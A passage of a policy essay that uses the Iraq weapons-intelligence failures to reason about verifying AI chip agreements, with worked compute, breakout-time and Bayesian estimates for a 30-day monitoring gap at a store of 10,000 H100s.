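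The new estimate relied on both the accounting gaps and a belief that Iraq had restarted production. Analysts believed this mainly because satellite pictures showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots, and Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. They inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again, then that so many shipments meant the army already had them, and finally that Iraq must have made more within the past year. If the trucks were there for some other reason, every later inference failed too. Blix raised a similar problem in February 2003, when he told the Council that reported movements at one depot could just as easily have been routine.

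Other evidence was less independent than it looked. One CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons was based on confidence about biological ones. The confidence about biological weapons depended almost entirely on an informant code-named Curveball, who had made up his story of mobile weapons laboratories.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country for the weapons. The WMD Commission reports that the group found in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had shown no credible sign of producing more since. It found no biological stockpile and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear weapons programme. It closely inspected the two depots with the strongest signs of chemical shipments and found no chemical weapons at either. However, it concluded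 that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume chemical weapons work once sanctions ended.

The team found dozens of chemical munitions, all from before 1991, and could not establish what had happened to hundreds of others. Even though investigators could move freely around the country and question captured officials, they could not account for every weapon. They could still say with high confidence that there was no stockpile, because they had searched for one and had other evidence about what Iraq had decided in 1991.

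Iraq's behaviour had been misleading partly because Saddam Hussein wanted to mislead Iran. The Survey Group concluded that he wanted sanctions lifted but was afraid to let Iran see that he had no weapons of mass destruction. Only a handful of people knew of the decision to destroy them. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that there were none, and some apparently still did not believe it. An Iraqi general could therefore have given inspectors a sincere but false account.

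The WMD Commission accepted that suspicion was a reasonable starting point. It criticised analysts for letting that suspicion harden until they in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. Some took contrary evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss them as sources of disinformation. In 12 years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

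A British inquiry led by Lord Butler also found that analysts tended to over-react to past errors, which created a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the accepted view (Committee of Privy Counsellors, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004).

The accounting gaps made a large stockpile believable, but it was weak new evidence that persuaded people it existed. Analysts had known about most of the discrepancies for years without claiming that Iraq had hundreds of tonnes of agent. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that American assessments before 2002 were generally accurate and cautious, and that the October 2002 estimate was a dramatic shift.

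### Why suspicion was reasonable

Analysts in 2002 had good reason to distrust Iraq's word. In 1991 Iraq denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes, though it had both. It turned its main biological weapons plant into an apparently civilian factory and did not admit to making biological agents until July 1995, when UNSCOM already had overwhelming evidence. American agencies had also badly underestimated the nuclear programme before the Gulf War.

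Iraq also did not cooperate fully when inspectors returned. It gave them prompt access, but most of its roughly 12,000-page declaration reprinted old documents. A table showing imports of about 650 kilograms of material for growing bacteria was missing, and someone had renumbered the pages. Iraq named fewer than 132 specialists from its whole chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's files showed more than 325 at one site. Blix contrasted this with South Africa, which had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and spent two years helping inspectors confirm it.

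Guessing too low was also dangerous. UNMOVIC found that mustard gas in Iraqi shells was still highly pure after 12 years, so the missing shells and bombs, if they had existed, could have killed soldiers without masks and protective suits. To people planning for a war, underestimating Iraq's weapons looked much worse than overestimating them, at least until the mistaken belief that Iraq had hidden weapons became one of the reasons for the war.

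Other governments' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee was highly critical of the chemical estimate, but in a passage reproduced by OnTheIssues it called the judgment about a small Scud force reasonable given the information available. ProCon quotes a defender of the October estimate, evidently someone involved in it, who still thought its judgments had been "on solid ground".

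Most of this argument is sound, but it supports precautions better than it supports the estimate. A commander can issue protective suits because a stockpile is possible, without anyone reporting that it probably exists. If analysts have already raised the estimate because guessing too low is dangerous, a commander who then adds a safety margin counts the same danger twice.

The Security Council had legally required Iraq to show that its weapons were gone, which added to the confusion. Iraq's failure to do so was a breach that could justify sanctions or more inspections. But the missing records were weak evidence of whether weapons remained, because Iraq would have lacked good records whether it had hidden the weapons or, as it actually did, destroyed them secretly.

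### Poor records and unprovable idleness in a chip store

An AI chip register could easily contain errors as large as Iraq's. Inspectors could not account for about 0.79% of Iraq's filled shells. In a store of 10,000 chips, the same share would leave about 79 chips unaccounted for, nearly five times the 16-H100 threshold above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. The chips might have been stolen, or a technician might have returned faulty ones to the manufacturer and forgotten to update the register.

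The draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This rule is sensible because it discourages states from scrapping chips in private, as Iraq did with its bombs. But an estimate of computing power should not treat a chip as usable just because the rule counts it as working.

Even if every chip is present, inspectors could make the same mistake about computing time that was made about Iraq's weapons. In the earlier example, 20,000 chip-days is the most that the 1,000 chips could have supplied while unmonitored. A report that the state "gained 20,000 chip-days" would repeat the mistake of October 2002 by treating what is unaccounted for as something the state is known to have.

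A chip owner might be unable to correct a similar mistake. Iraq's destruction of weapons in 1991 at least left fragments, chemical traces and witnesses, and in February 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying its chemical weapons. Storing idle chips leaves no comparable evidence.

A state might also refuse access for reasons unrelated to the chips. It may have military work in the next building, or want a rival to overestimate its AI programme, much as Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to overestimate his weapons. Inspectors should record the refusal and treat it as a breach if the agreement forbids it, but they cannot infer from it how many chips ran.

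When Iraq released long-hidden documents in 1995, the release reinforced suspicions that it was still hiding more. That reaction was understandable, but it taught Iraq that telling more of the truth could make its position worse. To encourage late corrections, an agreement on chips could let operators correct the register without penalty for a set period after any monitoring gap, provided they show inspectors the chips or their remains.

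## A worked example: 10,000 stored chips, a 30-day gap and the breakout estimate

Suppose a state keeps 10,000 Nvidia H100s in a declared store, all switched off. Monitoring stops for 30 days, and then inspectors return and recount the chips without error. This example shows how much computing the state could have hidden during the gap, and how far that should change an estimate of its breakout time.

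### The most the chips could have done

The limits in this example come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP. It also requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues present these numbers as best guesses that need more study.

An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, the short number format that makes training fastest. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the example assumes that they reach 50 percent of their top speed, as Scher and colleagues do in their cost estimates. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip-day gives

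1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 8.55 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

At that rate, reaching the banned level would take about 11,700 chip-days. All 10,000 chips would reach it in 28 hours. Over the full 30 days, 390 chips would be enough, and the other 9,610 could stay switched off.

If every chip ran for all 30 days, the store would supply 300,000 chip-days, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nearly 26 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the same amount of computing could have trained it eight times.

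Other proposals set different limits. Of the plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two would ban it above 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chip-days to reach it | Time for all 10,000 chips | Chips needed over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (monitoring begins) | 117 | 17 minutes | 4 |
| 10²³ (post-training ban) | 1,170 | 2.8 hours | 39 |
| 10²⁴ (training ban) | 11,700 | 28 hours | 390 |
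| 10²⁵ (another proposal) | 117,000 | 12 days | 3,900 |
| 10²⁷ (two other proposals) | 11.7 million | 3.2 years | 390,000 |

If the agreement sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, all 10,000 chips running at full capacity for 30 days would reach less than 3 percent of it. How serious a 30-day lapse is therefore depends heavily on the limit negotiators choose.

The margin is smaller with newer chips. About 170 of Nvidia's B200s, which each perform roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, and 10,000 could do it in 12 hours.

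*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way of using such totals called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. For these 10,000 chips, that argument works only if the gap lasted less than 28 hours. A 30-day gap leaves 300,000 chip-days unverified, and the argument requires fewer than 11,700.

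### Discounts for power, set-up and failures

The maximum is 300,000 chip-days, and an actual violator would get far less. Electricity is probably the largest obstacle. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, running all 10,000 chips would take about 10 megawatts, and a building meant for storage may have far less. The owner would also have to install cooling and network cables, start the chips, deal with breakdowns, and put everything back before the inspectors came.

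The table applies some invented but fairly ordinary discounts, one after another.

| Assumption | Chip-days left | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 chips run for 30 days | 300,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| The site can power only 2,000 chips | 60,000 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Set-up and packing take 8 of the 30 days | 44,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Breakdowns and slow links waste a quarter of what is left | 33,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

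Together these reductions lower the ceiling by 89 percent, but the result is still almost three times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. With the same lost time and waste, a violator would need about 710 chips to reach that limit, up from 390.

Inspectors should trust the discount for limited power more than the others, because they can still measure the maximum load of a cable or transformer after the gap. Set-up time depends on how well the state prepared, and a state that planned the interruption might have had the racks and cooling waiting. For a cautious estimate, inspectors would therefore subtract the power discount and treat the others as guesses.

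Even the power limit applies only to chips that stayed in the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by outdoor units like those on many commercial buildings. At that density, 390 chips would fit in four containers, and 710 in eight.

Networking could be a firmer constraint. Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting the links between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to anything else. One group of 128 chips running for 30 days would do about a third of a banned training run. But Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several groups with slow links between them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that evaders could train near-frontier models this way.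 The runs it considers last from several months to about two years, however, so a 30-day gap would favour a state that could connect its chips with fast links. An owner with a month of unmonitored access might be able to do that by replacing the slow cables.

### The effect on breakout time

A model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP would break the rules, but other governments might fear a larger model more, such as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP. Training that model would take 1.17 million chip-days, so a state that broke out with these 10,000 chips would need 117 days once it had power and cooling for all of them.

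If the chips stood idle during the gap, the estimate is still 117 days when the inspectors return. If the state ran all of them for the 30 days and saved the partly trained model, 87 days of training remain. If it finished the forbidden model during the gap, the remaining time is zero, and the state would still have the model even if inspectors switched off or destroyed every chip.

By the arithmetic above, the state could not have finished a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 30 days, because the stored chips could do at most about a quarter of that computing. But governments do not know exactly how much computing a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 2.6 × 10²⁵ about 15 months later, which the stored chips could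 complete within the gap. The 87 days would therefore fall to zero if the estimate of the computing needed were 15 months out of date, or if the state's methods were 15 months ahead of what outsiders assume.

The gap makes almost no difference to breakout time for a model just over the legal limit, because a state with 10,000 working chips could already train one in 28 hours before the cameras failed. Monitoring would have alerted other governments when someone switched the chips on, 28 hours before the model was finished, but during the gap they would have had no notice. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

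### Running models that already exist

The state might have trained nothing and instead used the chips to run AI models it already had. The draft treaty's FLOP limits would not count that work because they apply only to training. The draft also restricts research into better AI methods, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework focuses on preventing training, and that controlling the use of finished models would take more invasive measures.

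In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that, according to OpenAI, a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. An agent is a running copy of a model working on a task, and one chip may serve many agents or only part of one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) does not give the number of chips used, so nobody outside the company can directly calculate how much of this work 10,000 H100s could do.

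Two rough methods give very different estimates of how many such efforts the stored chips could run in 30 days. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write), or about 41 a second for each agent. If each stored chip could produce 100 tokens a second from a comparable model, the store could match that output about 20 times. An estimate based on price gives only about one. The gap contains 7.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, roughly the price of one such effort. The customer price probably includes a profit and the cost of all the material the agents read, so the true answer may lie between one and 20. The state would also need a model that good, and OpenAI used an internal one it had not released.

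Even at the low end, this matters for breakout because the agents could do AI research. If a month of their work achieved as much as an average year of progress in training methods, the 10²⁶ FLOP model would need a third as much computing, and the 117 days would fall to 39. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery on that scale would cut the 117 days to 16.

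By comparison, a state that used the chips for training throughout the gap would save only 30 days. Running existing models to do research could therefore be more dangerous, though it is also less certain, since the research may fail and new methods need testing. An estimate that counts only the FLOP a state could have put into training leaves out this risk.

### Updating a 5 percent suspicion

Suppose that before the recount, inspectors think there is a 5 percent chance that the state ran the chips. This starting figure is called a prior. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should change the prior according to how much more likely that evidence is if the state ran the chips than if it did not.

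Even if the recount finds all 10,000 chips, the estimated probability that they were used during the 30-day gap should stay at 5 percent, because chips would pass the recount whether or not they had been used. If inspectors report only that "the recount was satisfactory", readers may lower their estimate anyway.

A test for wear can do more, if it works. Assume that the test of this store comes back clean 40 percent of the time if the state ran the chips, and 95 percent of the time if it did not. These rates are invented, like those in the earlier example of testing 100 chips. After a clean result, the chance that the state ran the chips is

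(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0200 / 0.9225 ≈ 2.2 percent.

Suppose 1,000 stores are in the same position. The owners of 50 ran their chips during the gap, and 20 of those stores pass the test anyway. The owners of the other 950 left their chips idle, and about 902 of those stores pass. In total, about 922 stores pass, including 20 whose chips were run.

The test would flag 30 stores whose owners ran the chips and about 48 whose owners did not. A flag therefore raises the probability that a state ran its chips from 5 percent to only 39 percent, so a government that treated it as proof would be wrong more often than right.

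| Suspicion before the checks | After a perfect recount | After a clean wear test | After a bad wear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.2% | 39% |
| 20% | 20% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 92% |

Repeating the test and getting a second clean result would lower the figure from 2.2 percent to 0.9 percent only if the two results were independent. If the chips passed the first time because they had rested for a week, they would probably pass again for the same reason. Different evidence, such as a guard's testimony or power company records, would be more useful than running the same program again.

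A test that leaves this much doubt might still discourage cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries, each of which can pay for monitoring and restart its own programme if it catches the other cheating. With the paper's illustrative figures, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating too risky. The wear test in this example catches misuse 60 percent of the time, though it would have to do so early enough for the other country to respond. Gan also points out that with a 32 percent chance of detection, 68 percent of attempts would succeed if a country made them anyway. Deterrence depends on what the potential cheat expects, but a government that wants to know what happened needs much better evidence.

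### Where the 5 percent could come from

There is no record of cheating under chip agreements from which to estimate the chance that a state would misuse a monitoring gap, because no such agreement has existed. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) studies how to model nuclear arms control inspections with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain events and the probabilities that link them. It notes that earlier data for setting these probabilities are also hard to find, which means many of the numbers have to be someone's judgment.

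Some evidence would still bear on that judgment. A lapse that began when a storm cut the power to several countries' sites is less suspicious than one that began when the host expelled the inspectors. The judgment would also depend on whether the state had broken similar agreements, had a team able to train a large model, and had bought generators or network cables shortly before the lapse. Intelligence agencies might have intercepted messages, but they may be unwilling to show them to the other side.

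People with the same aims and the same information can still disagree widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. *Additional research for Plan A*, its July 2026 follow-up, says many of the team had different intuitions about secret AI projects. A reader's comment quotes the group's estimate of how much computing power China could divert before such a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, a 14-fold difference.

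Rival governments would disagree more because their interests differ. The host would want a low prior to close the matter, while a government that disliked the agreement could choose a high one and call the arrangement unverifiable. In the table above, a party that starts at 1 percent and one that starts at 20 percent both become less suspicious after a clean wear test, but their figures remain more than 20 times apart.

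Daley describes a similar dispute from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

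It would help to separate the parts of the calculation that experts can settle from those they cannot. Both sides could jointly run wear tests on chips with known histories and agree how often a used or an unused chip passes. Daley recommends such tests, with agreed assumptions about what a cheat could do, independent repetition and published uncertainty ranges. Each government could then apply the agreed rates to its own prior. They would still reach different conclusions, but each could see that they disagreed about trust and not about the test. This is best done before any gap, when neither side knows which answer it will want.

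### Four ways to report the result

Suppose that before any wear test, inspectors think it 95 percent likely that the chips stood idle, which leaves 117 days until the state could finish the 10²⁶ FLOP model. They think it 4 percent likely that the state trained the model for a month and saved the progress, which leaves 87 days, and 1 percent likely that it finished the model during the gap because the model needed less computing than expected. They could report this in four ways.

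| Method | What the report would give | What a reader might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 days | That this is very unlikely |
| Probability-weighted average | About 115 days | That the state may already have the model |
| Scenario range | 117, 87 or 0 days, with the assumptions behind each | Which scenario is likely, unless the report adds probabilities |
| No estimate | Nothing | How long the state would need even if it had behaved |

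The worst-case estimate is simple and, in one sense, safe, but it responds poorly to evidence. A clean wear test, an honest witness and a low power limit would all make misuse less likely, yet the estimate would stay at zero days as long as misuse remained possible. It would probably stay there permanently, since the state could never prove that its chips were idle. The state would have little reason to help inspectors, because nothing it showed them could improve the estimate. Governments that heard "zero days" after every lapse might also stop reacting to it. Or they might come to treat possible misuse as a fact, as American analysts did with the possibility that Iraq had chemical weapons.

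The average is

0.95 × 117 + 0.04 × 87 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 115 days.

The average is close to 117 days, but none of the three histories leaves the state with 115 days of work. The closeness offers little reassurance, because the average barely reflects the 1 percent chance that the state already has the forbidden model. Removing the finished model from the calculation and giving its 1 percent to the partly trained one raises the average by less than a day, to 115.5 days.

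Breakout time cannot fall below zero, so a disaster can subtract at most 117 days, and a 1 percent chance of one lowers the average by about one day. The harm from a finished model has no such limit. The average is a poor guide for this decision because officials need to know whether they have enough time to act. It suits decisions such as how many spare cameras to order, where small losses and gains cancel out over many repetitions.

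A more useful single number would be the chance that the remaining time is shorter than the time a government needs to respond. If a response takes 60 days to organise, that chance is 1 percent, because the remaining time is that short only if the model is already finished. If it takes 100 days, the chance is 5 percent. An official could compare either figure with the cost of preparing earlier. A clean wear test would lower both figures.

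Giving a range of scenarios keeps the three possible histories separate. Iran Watch did this after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, giving times from weeks to years even though it thought prediction was impossible. For the chip store, each scenario also calls for a different precaution. The precaution is ordinary monitoring in the 117-day case and a search for stored model weights in the 87-day case. In the zero-day case, guarding the chips is no longer enough, and governments would have to prepare for a rival that already has the model.

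Readers tend to pick the end of a range that suits them, so a hawk will quote zero and the host government will quote 117. Adding probabilities makes this selective quoting harder, but it brings back the dispute over priors. One way around that dispute is to print the results for several priors side by side, say 1, 5 and 20 percent, which shows readers how much the answer depends on trust.

Inspectors at the chip store should report 117 days as the estimate for a state that did nothing wrong. That figure is sound because they know how many chips they found and how fast the chips run. They should decline to estimate only how likely each history was, because they cannot support such an estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security decided to give no estimate for Iran, which avoids false precision, but the case for doing so is weaker here because it would also discard the sound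 figure.

### How the doubt ages

Uncertainty about a single gap can matter less over time. If better training methods kept cutting the computing needed to train an equally good model by a factor of three a year, then after about three years a developer could match the most powerful model the gap might have produced using under 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft treaty allows. By then it would hardly matter whether the state had secretly trained such a model, because anyone could openly train an equally good one.

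That would be little reassurance to anyone who wanted the agreement to work, because it is meant to prevent such progress. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 20 percent a year, the doubt would take almost 18 years to expire in the same way. An old gap in monitoring therefore matters for longer when an agreement works well. The technical body could also lower the legal limit as methods improved, which would delay the expiry further.

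Stored chips lose value as better ones appear. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* assumes that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.37 times a year, or nearly five times over five years. A warehouse of H100s would gradually become a smaller share of the computing power a rich state could assemble. But training methods have been improving faster, which reduces the number of chips needed to train a given model. Matching a model that takes 390 chips running for a month today would take 130 chips a year from now and about 43 in two years. An old store is therefore worth less money, but it could still produce a more capable model in a later monitoring gap than in an earlier one.

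A state that saved model weights could keep them indefinitely and improve them without the stored chips. The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and sixteen H100s could do 10²³ FLOP of further training in 73 days, which is as much as the draft allows for post-training. The state could also save a partly trained model and resume training it during the next lapse.

That makes repeated gaps much worse than a single one. If the state kept its progress from one gap to the next, four 30-day gaps would be enough to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run.

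| 30-day gaps so far | Most of the 10²⁶ FLOP run that could be complete | Days left after a decision to break out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 87 |
| 2 | 51% | 57 |
| 3 | 77% | 27 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

The four gaps are not independent, because they involve the same government with the same motives. If inspectors put the chance of misuse at 5 percent for each gap and treated the gaps as unrelated, they would calculate the chance that the state used all four as 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. If they instead thought there was a 5 percent chance that the state was the type that uses every gap, the chance that it used all four would be 1 in 20. An inspectorate that considered each gap resolved after a satisfactory recount would be working with something like the first number, when the second might be closer to the truth. It should instead keep a running total of unmonitored chip-days for each state and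 judge each new gap against that total.

A gap late in an agreement may also do more damage than the same gap at the start. In Gan's model, the two countries stop developing better AI but keep building computing capacity, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up with its rival. The time the rival has to respond falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. A lost month is therefore about 8 percent of the response time at the start and 17 percent after two years. These figures rest on assumptions about one imagined pair of countries, but the response time should shrink wherever computing capacity keeps growing.

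Gan also calculates when cooperation stops being worthwhile, which is when the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. In his example this happens after 18.9 months, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months. A country that could not rule out a secret one-month head start by its rival would have to plan on a response time one month shorter. By interpolation between his figures, it would reach the same point at around month 15. An unexplained 30-day gap could therefore shorten the agreement by about four months, even if the chips had never been switched on.

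Time can help in one respect, because secrets leak. Suppose that if the state had run the chips, there would be a 20 percent chance each year that a defector, a stolen document or a suspiciously good model would reveal it. After five years with no such evidence, a suspicion of 5 percent should fall to about 1.7 percent, a slightly larger drop than the clean wear test achieved in one visit. The 20 percent figure is also invented, and it would be lower for a state that used few people and controlled them closely. Whistleblower protection would raise it, but would have to last for years after the gap, since the technicians who know what happened may not feel safe talking until they have left their jobs or their country.
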